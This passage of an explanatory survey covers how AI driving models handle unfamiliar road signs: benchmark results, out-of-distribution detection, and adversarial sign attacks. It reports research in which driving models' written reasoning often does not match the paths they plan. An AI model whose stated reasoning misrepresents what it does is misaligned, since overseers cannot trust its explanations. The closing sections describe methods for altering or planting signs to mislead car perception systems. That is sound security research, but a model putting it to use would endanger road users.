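| InternVL3-78B, untuned | 68.0% | 63.6% |
| SignReasoner (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 73.2% | 84.1% |
| SignReasoner (Pangu-MM-7B) | 80.0% | 84.1% |

Even the best untuned model got about a third of the descriptions wrong. These models typically miscounted the arrows, mistook one kind of arrow for another, or applied a U-turn prohibition to the wrong lane. After training, the small models beat untuned ones ten times their size.

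These gains come from changes to the weights before the test, so they don't show that the original models could have read the signs with a better prompt. The structure scores probably also overstate how much the models' understanding improved, because the untuned models had to use an unfamiliar format and any list the software couldn't parse counted as wrong. Both models gained about 25 points on the captioning test, which avoids this problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error for 195 signs is about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain those gains.

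Almost all of the improvement came from the first stage. Reinforcement learning raised the number of correct structures from 163 to 164 for the Pangu model and from 162 to 164 for the Qwen model, gains that could easily be luck.

Wang, Lin and Zhao attribute the low untuned scores to a lack of compositional generalisation. The Zhongshan Road error fits that diagnosis, but the scores alone don't establish it, because mistakes in reading individual details could also lower them. If a model read each detail correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a sign with 12 details entirely right only about 69% of the time (0.97¹²), even if it combined them perfectly. A direct test would leave certain combinations out of training, keep their parts in, and compare accuracy on the omitted combinations with accuracy on the trained ones. The published scores don't separate new combinations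 from familiar ones.

The structure test may also miss wrong details, because it accepts free text that is more than 80% similar to the right answer. Depending on how the software measures similarity, it could accept "07:00–08:00" for "07:00–09:00", which differ in one character out of eleven. The test images, like those in TS-1M, are already cropped to the sign, and they show only Chinese signs. The untuned models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

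### Does reasoning before answering help?

SignReasoner includes a simple form of reasoning, in which the model describes a sign before listing its units. Adding the description raised each model's structure score by about three points, or five or six signs out of 195, which is too few to be sure of a benefit.

Newer general models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps on tasks that are easy for people. They used 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. Some questions involve following arrows, counting objects or reading text in a picture, and reading a complex road sign requires the same skills.

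The researchers ran each question six times and computed a strict score for each group. If the model got variant *j* right *c*ⱼ times out of six, the group's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This is the probability that four attempts drawn from the six at each variant are all correct. A single wrong answer among the 24 lowers the group's score from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

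For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, more reasoning made a large difference to calculation and rule-following but hardly any to vision:

| Type of question | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and algorithmic | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

A likely reason is that the model writes its reasoning after the image encoder has turned the picture into numbers. If those numbers don't clearly record which way an arrow bends, reasoning can do little to recover the direction. It could still help with later steps, such as working out whether 8:30 falls between 7 and 9.

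Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). These closely match the errors on complex signs. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail. A self-driving car would make a similar mistake if it read "no entry except bicycles" as an ordinary no-entry sign.

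The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts, and allowing it four attempts raised the chance of at least one correct answer only to 97.9%. Nearly all of its errors recurred on every attempt, so a vote among several answers to the same picture would not have corrected them.

The 73% is not an error rate for road signs, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and most of the pictures are AI-generated. Another model sorted the errors by cause, although a second one arrived at nearly the same share (72%). Individual people working without tools answered the original question of each group correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on the full set. But in the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision, where the models did worst.

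*HumanSightBench* (2026) also points to vision as a weakness. Its 2,876 visual questions were chosen because people can solve them, but the best of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly within three tries.

### Driving models that reason in words

Understanding a sign is useful only if it changes how the car drives. Several recent driving models write a short explanation of what they are about to do and then output a path. Their developers hope this will help in situations that are rare in the training data.

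#### NVIDIA's Alpamayo

NVIDIA introduced one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and plans the car's path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA compared it with a version trained to output only paths, testing both on 75 difficult 20-second scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives.

| Share of scenes in which the car | Paths only | Reasoning and paths |
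|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Came too close to another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |

Only the first row of the table suggests a benefit. The difference in the second row is one percentage point, which is less than one scene out of 75 and well within the error. NVIDIA chose the scenes for their dense interactions between road users rather than for unfamiliar signs, and the other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The figures in the table are from simulation, though NVIDIA also used the model to drive a car on city streets and reports a response time of 99 milliseconds.

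In November 2026, NVIDIA described Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model for a car's own computer. According to *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the model writes out its reasoning only when needed and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time, so reasoning in words no longer has to be too slow for driving. NVIDIA also reports that reinforcement learning in simulation improved the model's driving by 48.9%, but that figure compares two versions of a reasoning model, so it doesn't measure what the reasoning contributes.

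#### Rare scenes from real roads

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo and other models on recordings of real roads. Their collection, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 scenes with road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and other uncommon situations. They scored each planned path from 0 to 10. A crash scores 0, leaving the road scores 1, and a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction scores up to 4. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores up to 7, and only a path like an expert's can score 10.

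The researchers scored each model as usual and again with its reasoning removed. They also checked how often the path included every action stated in the reasoning.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without | Path matched all stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |

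Most of the reasoning models did better than the three models that don't reason in words, which scored between 2.74 and 3.52. But the reasoning produced at inference can't explain this lead, since removing it changed the scores very little. The models also differ in size and training data. Training on written explanations may improve a network even if it later drives without writing any. That would fit NVIDIA's own comparison, in which the two versions were trained differently.

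When a model's stated actions and its planned path disagreed, which was better depended on the model. The stated actions scored higher in 86% of these cases for AutoVLA and 80% for OneVL, but only 38% for Alpamayo 2, whose paths were usually better. A car could therefore describe an unfamiliar sign correctly and disobey it, or misdescribe it and still drive correctly. The tests used recordings, in which other road users can't react to the planned path, and Wagner and colleagues don't report results for signs separately.

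#### Changing the words to see if the path changes

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the models' reasoning, changing "left" to "right", for example, and then let the model plan a path from the altered text. They subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase to account for the effect of wording alone. Reversing the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path at most 19% as much as blanking out its cameras did. Removing the text affected AutoVLA more than reversing its meaning did.

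*CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons, such as emergency braking and rapid acceleration, and found no measurable effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path. The two studies differ on whether the words have a small effect, but both found that the camera images matter far more.

Manalu and colleagues also compared stated directions with actual ones. When Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning included a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would predict. This figure may somewhat understate the agreement, because they judged the side by where the path ended. On a road that bends to the right, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up further right. AutoVLA's path went the stated way in 187 of 202 scenes on one collection of recordings and in 66 of 74 on another, so a close match between words and path is possible.

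A driving model doesn't need to reason in words to do well in simulation, either. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a planner with 68 million weights that produces no written reasoning and trains in under a day. The planner outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. Its training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have given it an advantage there.

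### How well people understand unfamiliar signs

People also misread unfamiliar signs. Guessability is how easily someone can use a thing correctly the first time. Researchers measure it by the time taken and the errors made, as *Investigation of the Contributory Factors to the Guessability of Traffic Signs* explains.

In *Study on the Relationship between Drivers’ Personal Characters and Non-Standard Traffic Signs*, no sign reached 85% correct responses, the researchers' threshold for high comprehensibility. Warning signs with only a symbol did best as a group, at just over 60%. Signs that combined a symbol with text did much worse, though this may be partly because designers use text for more complicated rules.

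Drivers also have difficulty with foreign signs. *Eye-Tracking Evaluation of Exit Advance Guide Signs in Highway Tunnels* cites research by Stephanie Hurtado on drivers and road signs in three countries. The drivers looked longer at unfamiliar signs and scored low on comprehension of foreign signs.

These results are a better human baseline for unfamiliar signs than the 98.84% from the German benchmark, which contained only common signs. They aren't directly comparable to SignReasoner's 80%, because the signs differed and the model had trained on similar ones. They do show that a comparison with human drivers shouldn't require perfect understanding. A fair comparison would give people and models the same new signs and ask both what a driver must do.

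#### Standard shapes and colours

Standard designs make it easier to guess what an unfamiliar sign means. In most countries that follow the Vienna Convention, a triangle with a red rim is a warning, a disc with a red rim is a prohibition or limit, and a blue disc is an instruction. A driver who can't identify the animal in a red-rimmed triangle still knows to expect a hazard.

A model can benefit in the same way, because features that respond to the outline and rim of known warning signs also respond to those of a new one. The outline is also larger than the symbol, so a camera can resolve it from farther away.

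A sign's shape and colour indicate the kind of rule but not its details. Speed limit signs, for example, differ only in their digits. Hours, weights and distances usually appear in small text, often in the local language.

The code can also mislead a driver or a model that learned it in another country. A yellow diamond marks a priority road in Germany but is the standard shape and colour for warning signs in the United States. A model trained mainly on German signs could therefore mistake an American warning sign for one that gives it the right of way.

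## Can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A car can react sensibly to an unfamiliar sign without identifying it. If the software flags the sign as unfamiliar, the car can ignore the model's label, slow down or rely on its map. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. Current methods are fairly good at spotting inputs that look very different from the training data, but much worse with a new sign that resembles a known one. Because unfamiliar signs are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

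### Novelty, naming and error

A model names a sign by picking the best label on its list, but to detect an unfamiliar sign it has to determine whether any of those labels fits. The three-class model that labelled an unknown weight-limit sign "no entry" with 80% confidence picked the best label without determining whether any fit.

Novelty is also different from error:

| Input | Unfamiliar? | Wrong label? |
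|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | No | Rarely |
| Distant speed limit with blurred digits | No | Often |
| Stop sign in light fog, with no fog in training | Yes | Rarely |
| Type of sign missing from the list | Yes | Always |

A self-driving car mainly needs to detect when its label for a sign is wrong. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) points out that researchers usually test new-input detection and error prediction separately, although a classifier in use faces both problems at once. The problems also interact because, according to *TrustLoRA* (2025), known classes are harder to distinguish from new ones when the known ones appear under changed conditions. A detector might therefore flag a foggy stop sign as new but miss a new sign in a clear picture.

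### How a detector scores an image

Most detectors compute a novelty score for each image and flag the image when the score reaches a chosen threshold. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest probability the model assigns to any class. A low value counts as a sign of novelty.

Unlike the softmax share, the energy score also reflects the overall level of the class scores. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, give it as

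$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{c}e^{z_c}$$

where $z_c$ is the score of class *c*. Higher energy suggests novelty. The table applies both measures to three sets of scores used earlier:

| Image | Class scores | Largest share | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | 6.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 97.6% | −6.02 |
| Unknown weight-limit sign | 2.1, 0.3, −0.4 | 80.2% | −2.32 |
| Image with low scores for every class | 1.0, −3.0, −4.0 | 97.6% | −1.02 |

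The softmax share is the same for the first and third images, but the energy separates them.

Other detectors use the embedding instead of the class scores. A simple version measures the distance to the nearest training images. The Mahalanobis distance compares the image's embedding **e** with the average embedding $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ of each class:

$$D(x)=\min_c\,(\mathbf e-\boldsymbol\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf e-\boldsymbol\mu_c)$$

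The matrix Σ records how much each number in the embedding normally varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1. An image that is 3 away from the class average in the first number gets a score of 1, because such a difference is ordinary, while an image that is 3 away in the second gets a score of 9. SignRAG's distance test applies the same principle to descriptions of signs instead of images.

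A fourth method trains several networks from different random starting points and checks whether they disagree. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, split the uncertainty of such a group into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\text{average of the predictions}\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\text{average of }H(\text{prediction})}_{\text{doubt within each model}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

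*H* is the entropy. If two networks each give 50% to "stop" and 50% to "no entry", the total is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If one gives 90% to "stop" and 10% to "no entry", and the other gives the reverse, the total is still 0.69, but 0.37 of it is disagreement. The method assumes that networks agree on images like those they were trained on and disagree on others. It also multiplies the computation by the number of networks.

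People can add their own knowledge to a detector as rules. Kirchheim and Ortmeier train separate networks to recognise properties such as colour and shape, then check those properties against rules, such as that a stop sign must be a red octagon. Each rule has a weight, and breaking the rule usually raises the novelty score by that amount, so the system can report which rule caused an alarm. Adding rules improved many existing detectors on several image collections. A blue stop sign would break the colour rule even if "stop" were the right label. Rules about rims and digits would not detect a new speed limit, because the sign would satisfy all of them.

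Mishra and colleagues use a simpler rule in their dashboard sign reader. If the classifier labels something an advertisement but its box is very small, the system changes the label to "unknown".

### Calibration and measures of detection

Softmax shares look like probabilities, and calibration is the extent to which they behave like them. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*,

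$$P(\text{label is correct}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

When a model is calibrated, 80% of the signs it labels with 80% confidence have the right label. Developers can improve calibration after training by dividing all class scores by a constant chosen on held-out images, a method called temperature scaling.

A well-calibrated model may still be unable to pick out its own errors. If it is right on 90% of images and reports 90% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong labels. In tests on small photographs in 100 classes, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but did not help the model choose when to withhold an answer. A model calibrated on familiar signs will also be miscalibrated on new types. Every label it gives a new type is wrong,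 so a calibrated confidence would be 0%, but its confidence is the largest of 43 softmax shares, which can never be below 2.3%.

Researchers usually report two measures of detection. One is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three familiar signs score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar sign scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random scores.

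The other measure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, then measure the share of familiar images that also trigger it. Wang and Xiao (2026) report this rate as FPR@95 in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Li and colleagues use the same abbreviation for the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses when it is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. The FPR@95 figures in the two papers are not comparable.

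### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar signs. For 100,000 signs, the result is:

| | Number of signs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

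$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{known}\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{1}{999}\approx 0.019$$

An alarm makes it 19 times as likely, in odds, that the sign is unfamiliar, but the odds started at 1 to 999.

A car that passes 200 signs an hour would get about ten alarms an hour, with a real one roughly every five hours. If it stopped each time, it would make about 53 unnecessary stops for every justified one. Stopping would reduce harm only if a justified stop prevented more than 53 times the harm that an unnecessary one causes. That is unlikely in fast traffic, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash and where many unfamiliar signs don't require any action. Slowing slightly does less harm, so a car could slow down on weak evidence that a sign is unfamiliar, and stop or ask a human for help only when the evidence is stronger.

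For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. If errors in different frames of a sign were independent, a detector that required alarms in at least three of five frames would nearly achieve this. Its false-alarm rate would be 0.12%, and 46% of its alarms would be real. But frames of the same sign are not independent, so a familiar sign that triggers a false alarm in one frame will often trigger one in others.

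### Results on near and far inputs

Current detectors do worse on standard tests than the 5% in this example. Wang and Xiao compared 18 methods on OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks. In one test, a network trained on photographs in 200 classes receives images from other classes. The "near" images show objects related to the known ones, while the "far" images include surface textures and pictures of nature.

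| Method | Near: AUROC | Near: false alarms at 95% detection | Far: AUROC | Far: false alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 83.3% | 54.8% | 90.1% | 35.4% |
| Energy | 82.5% | 60.2% | 90.9% | 34.9% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 81.6% | 60.2% | 93.2% | 27.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 82.6% | 54.0% | 88.1% | 32.5% |
| CADRef | 85.6% | 53.0% | 95.5% | 19.6% |

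CADRef, a 2025 method that compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, did best on all four measures. But when set to catch 95% of the near images, it also rejected more than half of the familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 were unfamiliar, about one alarm in 560 would be real if the unfamiliar inputs were near, and about one in 200 if they were far.

A decorative board or an advertisement would be a far input for a sign reader, and a new speed-limit variant would be a near one. A sign for 35 has the same disc, rim and style of digits as the 30 and 40 signs a model was trained on, so its embedding probably lies close to theirs. The OpenOOD tests contain no such signs, so their percentages show how hard near inputs are in general but don't predict a sign reader's error rate.

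The best method also depends on the classifier. On a network with 1,000 classes, Scale, which rescales the network's features before scoring, reached a near AUROC of 81.4%, compared with 76.0% for the softmax share. On a network with ten classes, Scale reached 82.6% and the softmax share 88.0%. In the per-dataset results of *CORE* (2026), the Mahalanobis distance reached 55.8% on a near set where the softmax share reached 78.7%. A developer therefore can't choose a detector from a published ranking and has to test it on the sign reader that will use it.

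Vision-language models still detect far inputs better than near ones, which resemble the known classes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP to compare each image with the known class names and with "negative" texts that describe other things. The method reached an AUROC of 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on NINCO, a near set. When the known classes came from a collection of small photographs, it scored 99.97% on handwritten digits but 84.2% on small photographs of other objects.

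#### Errors in the tests themselves

Low scores can also come from a faulty test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, examined a detector for scanned documents that had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test labeled memos as unfamiliar, but memos were in both the model's training data and the detector's reference data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911.

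Balachandran then looked for signs of the same mistake in 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections. Only one pair looked suspicious, which Balachandran attributes to its two collections being similar. The mistake therefore doesn't seem to explain the generally low scores on near inputs. Someone building a road-sign test could easily make the same mistake, for example by treating a rare warning sign as new when a few pictures of it remain in the training set.

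### Do these methods measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that the common scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Softmax shares and energy reflect how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, and distance reflects how unusual the input's features are. They show that these scores can therefore flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones.

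In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the embeddings of the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. A sign reader could fail in the same way if its list included only one animal warning and it recognised that sign by the outline of four legs.

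A model can also be uncertain about familiar images, because many ordinary photographs contain several objects and more than one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images of new classes, scores based on uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, these scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

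They also tested the usual remedies:

- *More training data for a group of models.* With enough familiar data, the models agree almost everywhere, including on unfamiliar images, so their disagreement becomes less useful.
- *An extra class for "anything else".* A network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, detected bottles and cans. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
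- *Training the network to be unsure about outside images.* This improved detection on most tests of new classes, but cut accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10%.
- *Larger models.* Even the features of a very large model trained on internet-scale data left an error of more than 5% on a near test, including for a classifier that had seen labelled examples of the new images.

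A model of how likely each image is under the training data doesn't solve the problem either. The odds that an image *x* is new are

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{known}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{new})}{p(x\mid\text{known})}\times\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{known})}$$

Training data can help to estimate *p*(*x* | known), but not *p*(*x* | new), which depends on which unfamiliar things the car will meet.

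Wang and Xiao's results support this part of the criticism. They tried moving each embedding towards the known class it most resembled before scoring it. AUROC rose by 1.1 points on validation images for the network they had tuned the method on, but it fell on all three other benchmarks. They also prove that any change that reverses the order of two images' scores will make detection worse for some choice of familiar and unfamiliar images.

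#### Replies to the criticism

A score that measures something other than novelty can still work where the two usually occur together, as they do for far inputs, though the criticism rules out a general guarantee. Balachandran calls the faulty document test complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, because a better test can remove that kind of failure. But the corrected tests also support part of that argument. Across 19 settings, a classifier with access to labelled examples of the unfamiliar class could usually separate it well (AUROC 0.87 to 1.00), and no detector without those examples matched the classifier. The model's responses contained the necessary information, but the detectors had no means of selecting which part of it to use.

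Another reply is to change the goal. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer. Researchers measure the model's coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its selective risk (the error rate on those answers). This goal is closer to what a car needs, because a correct label for a foggy stop sign counts as a success even if the fog is new. Measuring uncertainty about the label also makes sense when the aim is to predict errors among known signs.

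Changing the goal doesn't help with a new type of sign, since any label the model accepts for it is wrong. The scores also become less reliable as conditions change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested models on simple artificial data and on cancer images from a different hospital, and found that the models increasingly gave wrong answers with high confidence as the data differed more from the training data. A developer who uses selective classification therefore still has to test it in fog and on signs left out of training.

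### Monitoring the operational design domain

A car can also check for conditions that its developers have listed in advance. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. If the car detects heavy snow and this domain excludes snow, it should either not start automated driving or move to a safe state.

Ünal and colleagues tested vision-language models on 232 road features for this purpose. If a model misses a feature, a car could drive itself where it shouldn't. For the 12 weather conditions, detection rates ranged from 32% for Molmo-72B to 77% for Llama 4 Maverick. These rates come from only 120 images, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 12 points. Most of the pictures show clear examples in daylight, which makes the task easier than monitoring a real drive.

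In that test, each image had only one main feature labelled, so Ünal and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. They therefore ran a second test on Mapillary Vistas, a large collection of street photographs in which people have marked the objects.

| Model | Share of marked objects found | Share of its detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 80% |
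| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 71% |
| Molmo-72B | 94% | 46% |

Gemini found the most objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false detection could make a car leave automated mode for no reason, which is dangerous in dense traffic. The objects in this test were mostly common, such as roads, buildings and standard signs. Bayes' rule implies that, at the same error rates, a larger share of detections would be false for a rare condition.

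A list of conditions to monitor also omits any that its designers didn't anticipate. A model that checks for snow, fog and missing lane markings may detect none of them on a road covered in spilled grain, and the car would keep driving.

### Finding hazards that nobody listed

In *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection*, Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues (2025) tried to find such hazards without a fixed list. They used 200 short driving videos with animals, debris and other unusual dangers. For a ten-second video, their system takes 25 frames and asks a vision-language model to describe the hazards in each. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, ranks the results. The system also asks a second vision-language model 20 times to name the objects on the road. GPT-4o-mini then keeps the hazards that appear in both sets of answers and picks out the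 unusual ones. Requiring both models to agree removes some invented hazards, but also any real hazard that either model misses. Finally, CLIP matches the descriptions to boxes already drawn around objects in the video.

The researchers scored the system by comparing the embedding of each description with that of a person's description of the same hazard. The average cosine similarity was 0.39, and they considered a description successful only above 0.80. The average combines missed hazards with descriptions that are partly right or worded differently, so it isn't a detection rate. The system produced no output in several videos, which lowered the average.

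Small objects were a particular problem because the matching step ignored anything less than 175 pixels wide or high. Mishra and colleagues' sign reader accepts boxes of 15 pixels. By the time an object reaches 175 pixels, a fast car may have little room to brake. The researchers also tested the system on recorded videos that they had sharpened and cleaned of noise, and its repeated questions may take too long for a moving car. The videos were chosen for their hazards, so the test doesn't show how often the system would raise a false alarm on an ordinary drive.

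## How easily can a sign be made to mislead a model?

For almost a decade, researchers have been altering signs to make models misread them, but most of the alterations they tested on production cars had no effect. Faking a sign is generally easier than hiding one, partly because many cars store each sign they detect. Models that can read can also be misled by written instructions on a planted sign.

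### Why a small change can alter the label

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong output, usually with changes that a person would overlook or discount. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, write the altered image as

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon,\qquad f(\tilde{x})\neq f(x)$$

where *x* is the original image, *ε* is the change and *f* is the model.

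Dirt or fog can change an image much more and leave the label correct. The difference is that the attacker picks changes that all push the model's scores in the same direction. Suppose that the score of one class is a single weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 crop, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every weight is either 0.002 or −0.002. If each value moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the total rises by

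$$0.01\times 0.002\times 150{,}528\approx 3.0$$

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is only 0.01 × 0.002 × √150,528 ≈ 0.008. In the earlier example of the unknown weight-limit sign, "no entry" and "stop" were 1.8 points apart. The chosen changes could reverse that order, but random ones of the same size almost never would. Real networks have many layers, but their scores often respond to small changes in a similar way.

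In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared random noise with noise chosen to mislead a specific model, using a system that edits pictures. Random noise made the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B pursue the attacker's goal in 2.7% of cases, while noise chosen against that model did so in 94.2%. The same chosen noise worked on two other models in only 3.3% and 1.3% of cases.

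Car manufacturers keep their models' weights secret, so an attacker normally has to design an alteration on a different model and hope that it also misleads the car's model. It sometimes does, probably because models trained on similar images learn some of the same features, including shortcuts that people ignore.

Such an alteration can also get past the novelty detectors that rely on class scores. It raises the score of the wrong class, which lowers the energy and makes the sign seem familiar.

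### The sticker experiments of 2018 and 2019

Two early methods, RP2 (2018) and SIB (2019), used printed patches or posters to hide real signs from research models or make the models detect signs that weren't there. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), RP2's developers reported a success rate of 63.5% at hiding signs, and SIB's developers reported 60.5%. Both rates are for the models the developers had used to design the patches.

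In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues at the electronics company Harman extended the experiments to a production car. They altered speed-limit signs with grey marks that could pass for wear or sun damage. They designed the marks using their own classifiers and expected fewer than 5% to work on the car, but some of the signs consistently fooled its sign reader as it drove past. This was the first published success against a commercial system, but it did not show how many other cars such attacks would work on.

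### A test of four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues addressed that question in a study they presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. They rebuilt RP2, SIB and a 2022 method called FTE, and used each method to design one alteration on each of two research detectors. This gave six altered versions of each sign, all meant to stop the car from detecting it. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph limit signs, so the researchers had 30 combinations of car, sign and alteration, and they tested each one three times.

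| Car | Sign | Altered versions that hid the sign | Does the car remember signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the alteration had no effect. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from car 2 in every run. That is a success rate of 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks moved to a new model. One of the two successful alterations used RP2, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its developers' own tests. An attack's poor results on research models therefore don't guarantee that a commercial system is safe from it.

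Three runs are too few to judge any single combination. An alteration that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row in about 6% of such tests. The 84 failed runs together are much better evidence that these attacks seldom work on commercial cars. However, the cars were tested only at 5 mph, in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high, because it counts every car from five brands, and they tested only four of those brands, with one model from each.

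### How memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake

Wang and colleagues suggest that a memory for signs is part of the explanation. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept theirs until they had passed the sign's position, however long that took. The design makes sense in normal driving, since a van may block the camera's view and a new speed limit only applies from the sign onwards.

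Such a memory has opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. To hide a sign, the attacker has to fool the model at every moment when the car could store the detection. To fake one, fooling it once is enough. If there are *n* independent moments and the model is fooled at each with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{hidden})=p^n\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{faked})=1-(1-p)^n$$

For five moments, this gives:

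| Chance of fooling the model at each moment | Hiding a sign succeeds | Faking a sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

Real frames are not independent, because the same alteration appears in all of them, often in the same light. In the extreme case, all five moments have the same outcome, so a 50% chance of success at each moment gives both attacks a 50% chance overall. The true success rate would therefore usually fall between 3% and 50% for hiding and between 50% and 97% for faking.

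A carmaker could make faking a sign harder by having the car store a sign only after several detections, but this would also make real signs easier to hide. If the model is fooled 20% of the time and the car requires only one detection out of five, faking succeeds 67% of the time and hiding 0.03%. If the car requires three detections out of five, both succeed about 6% of the time.

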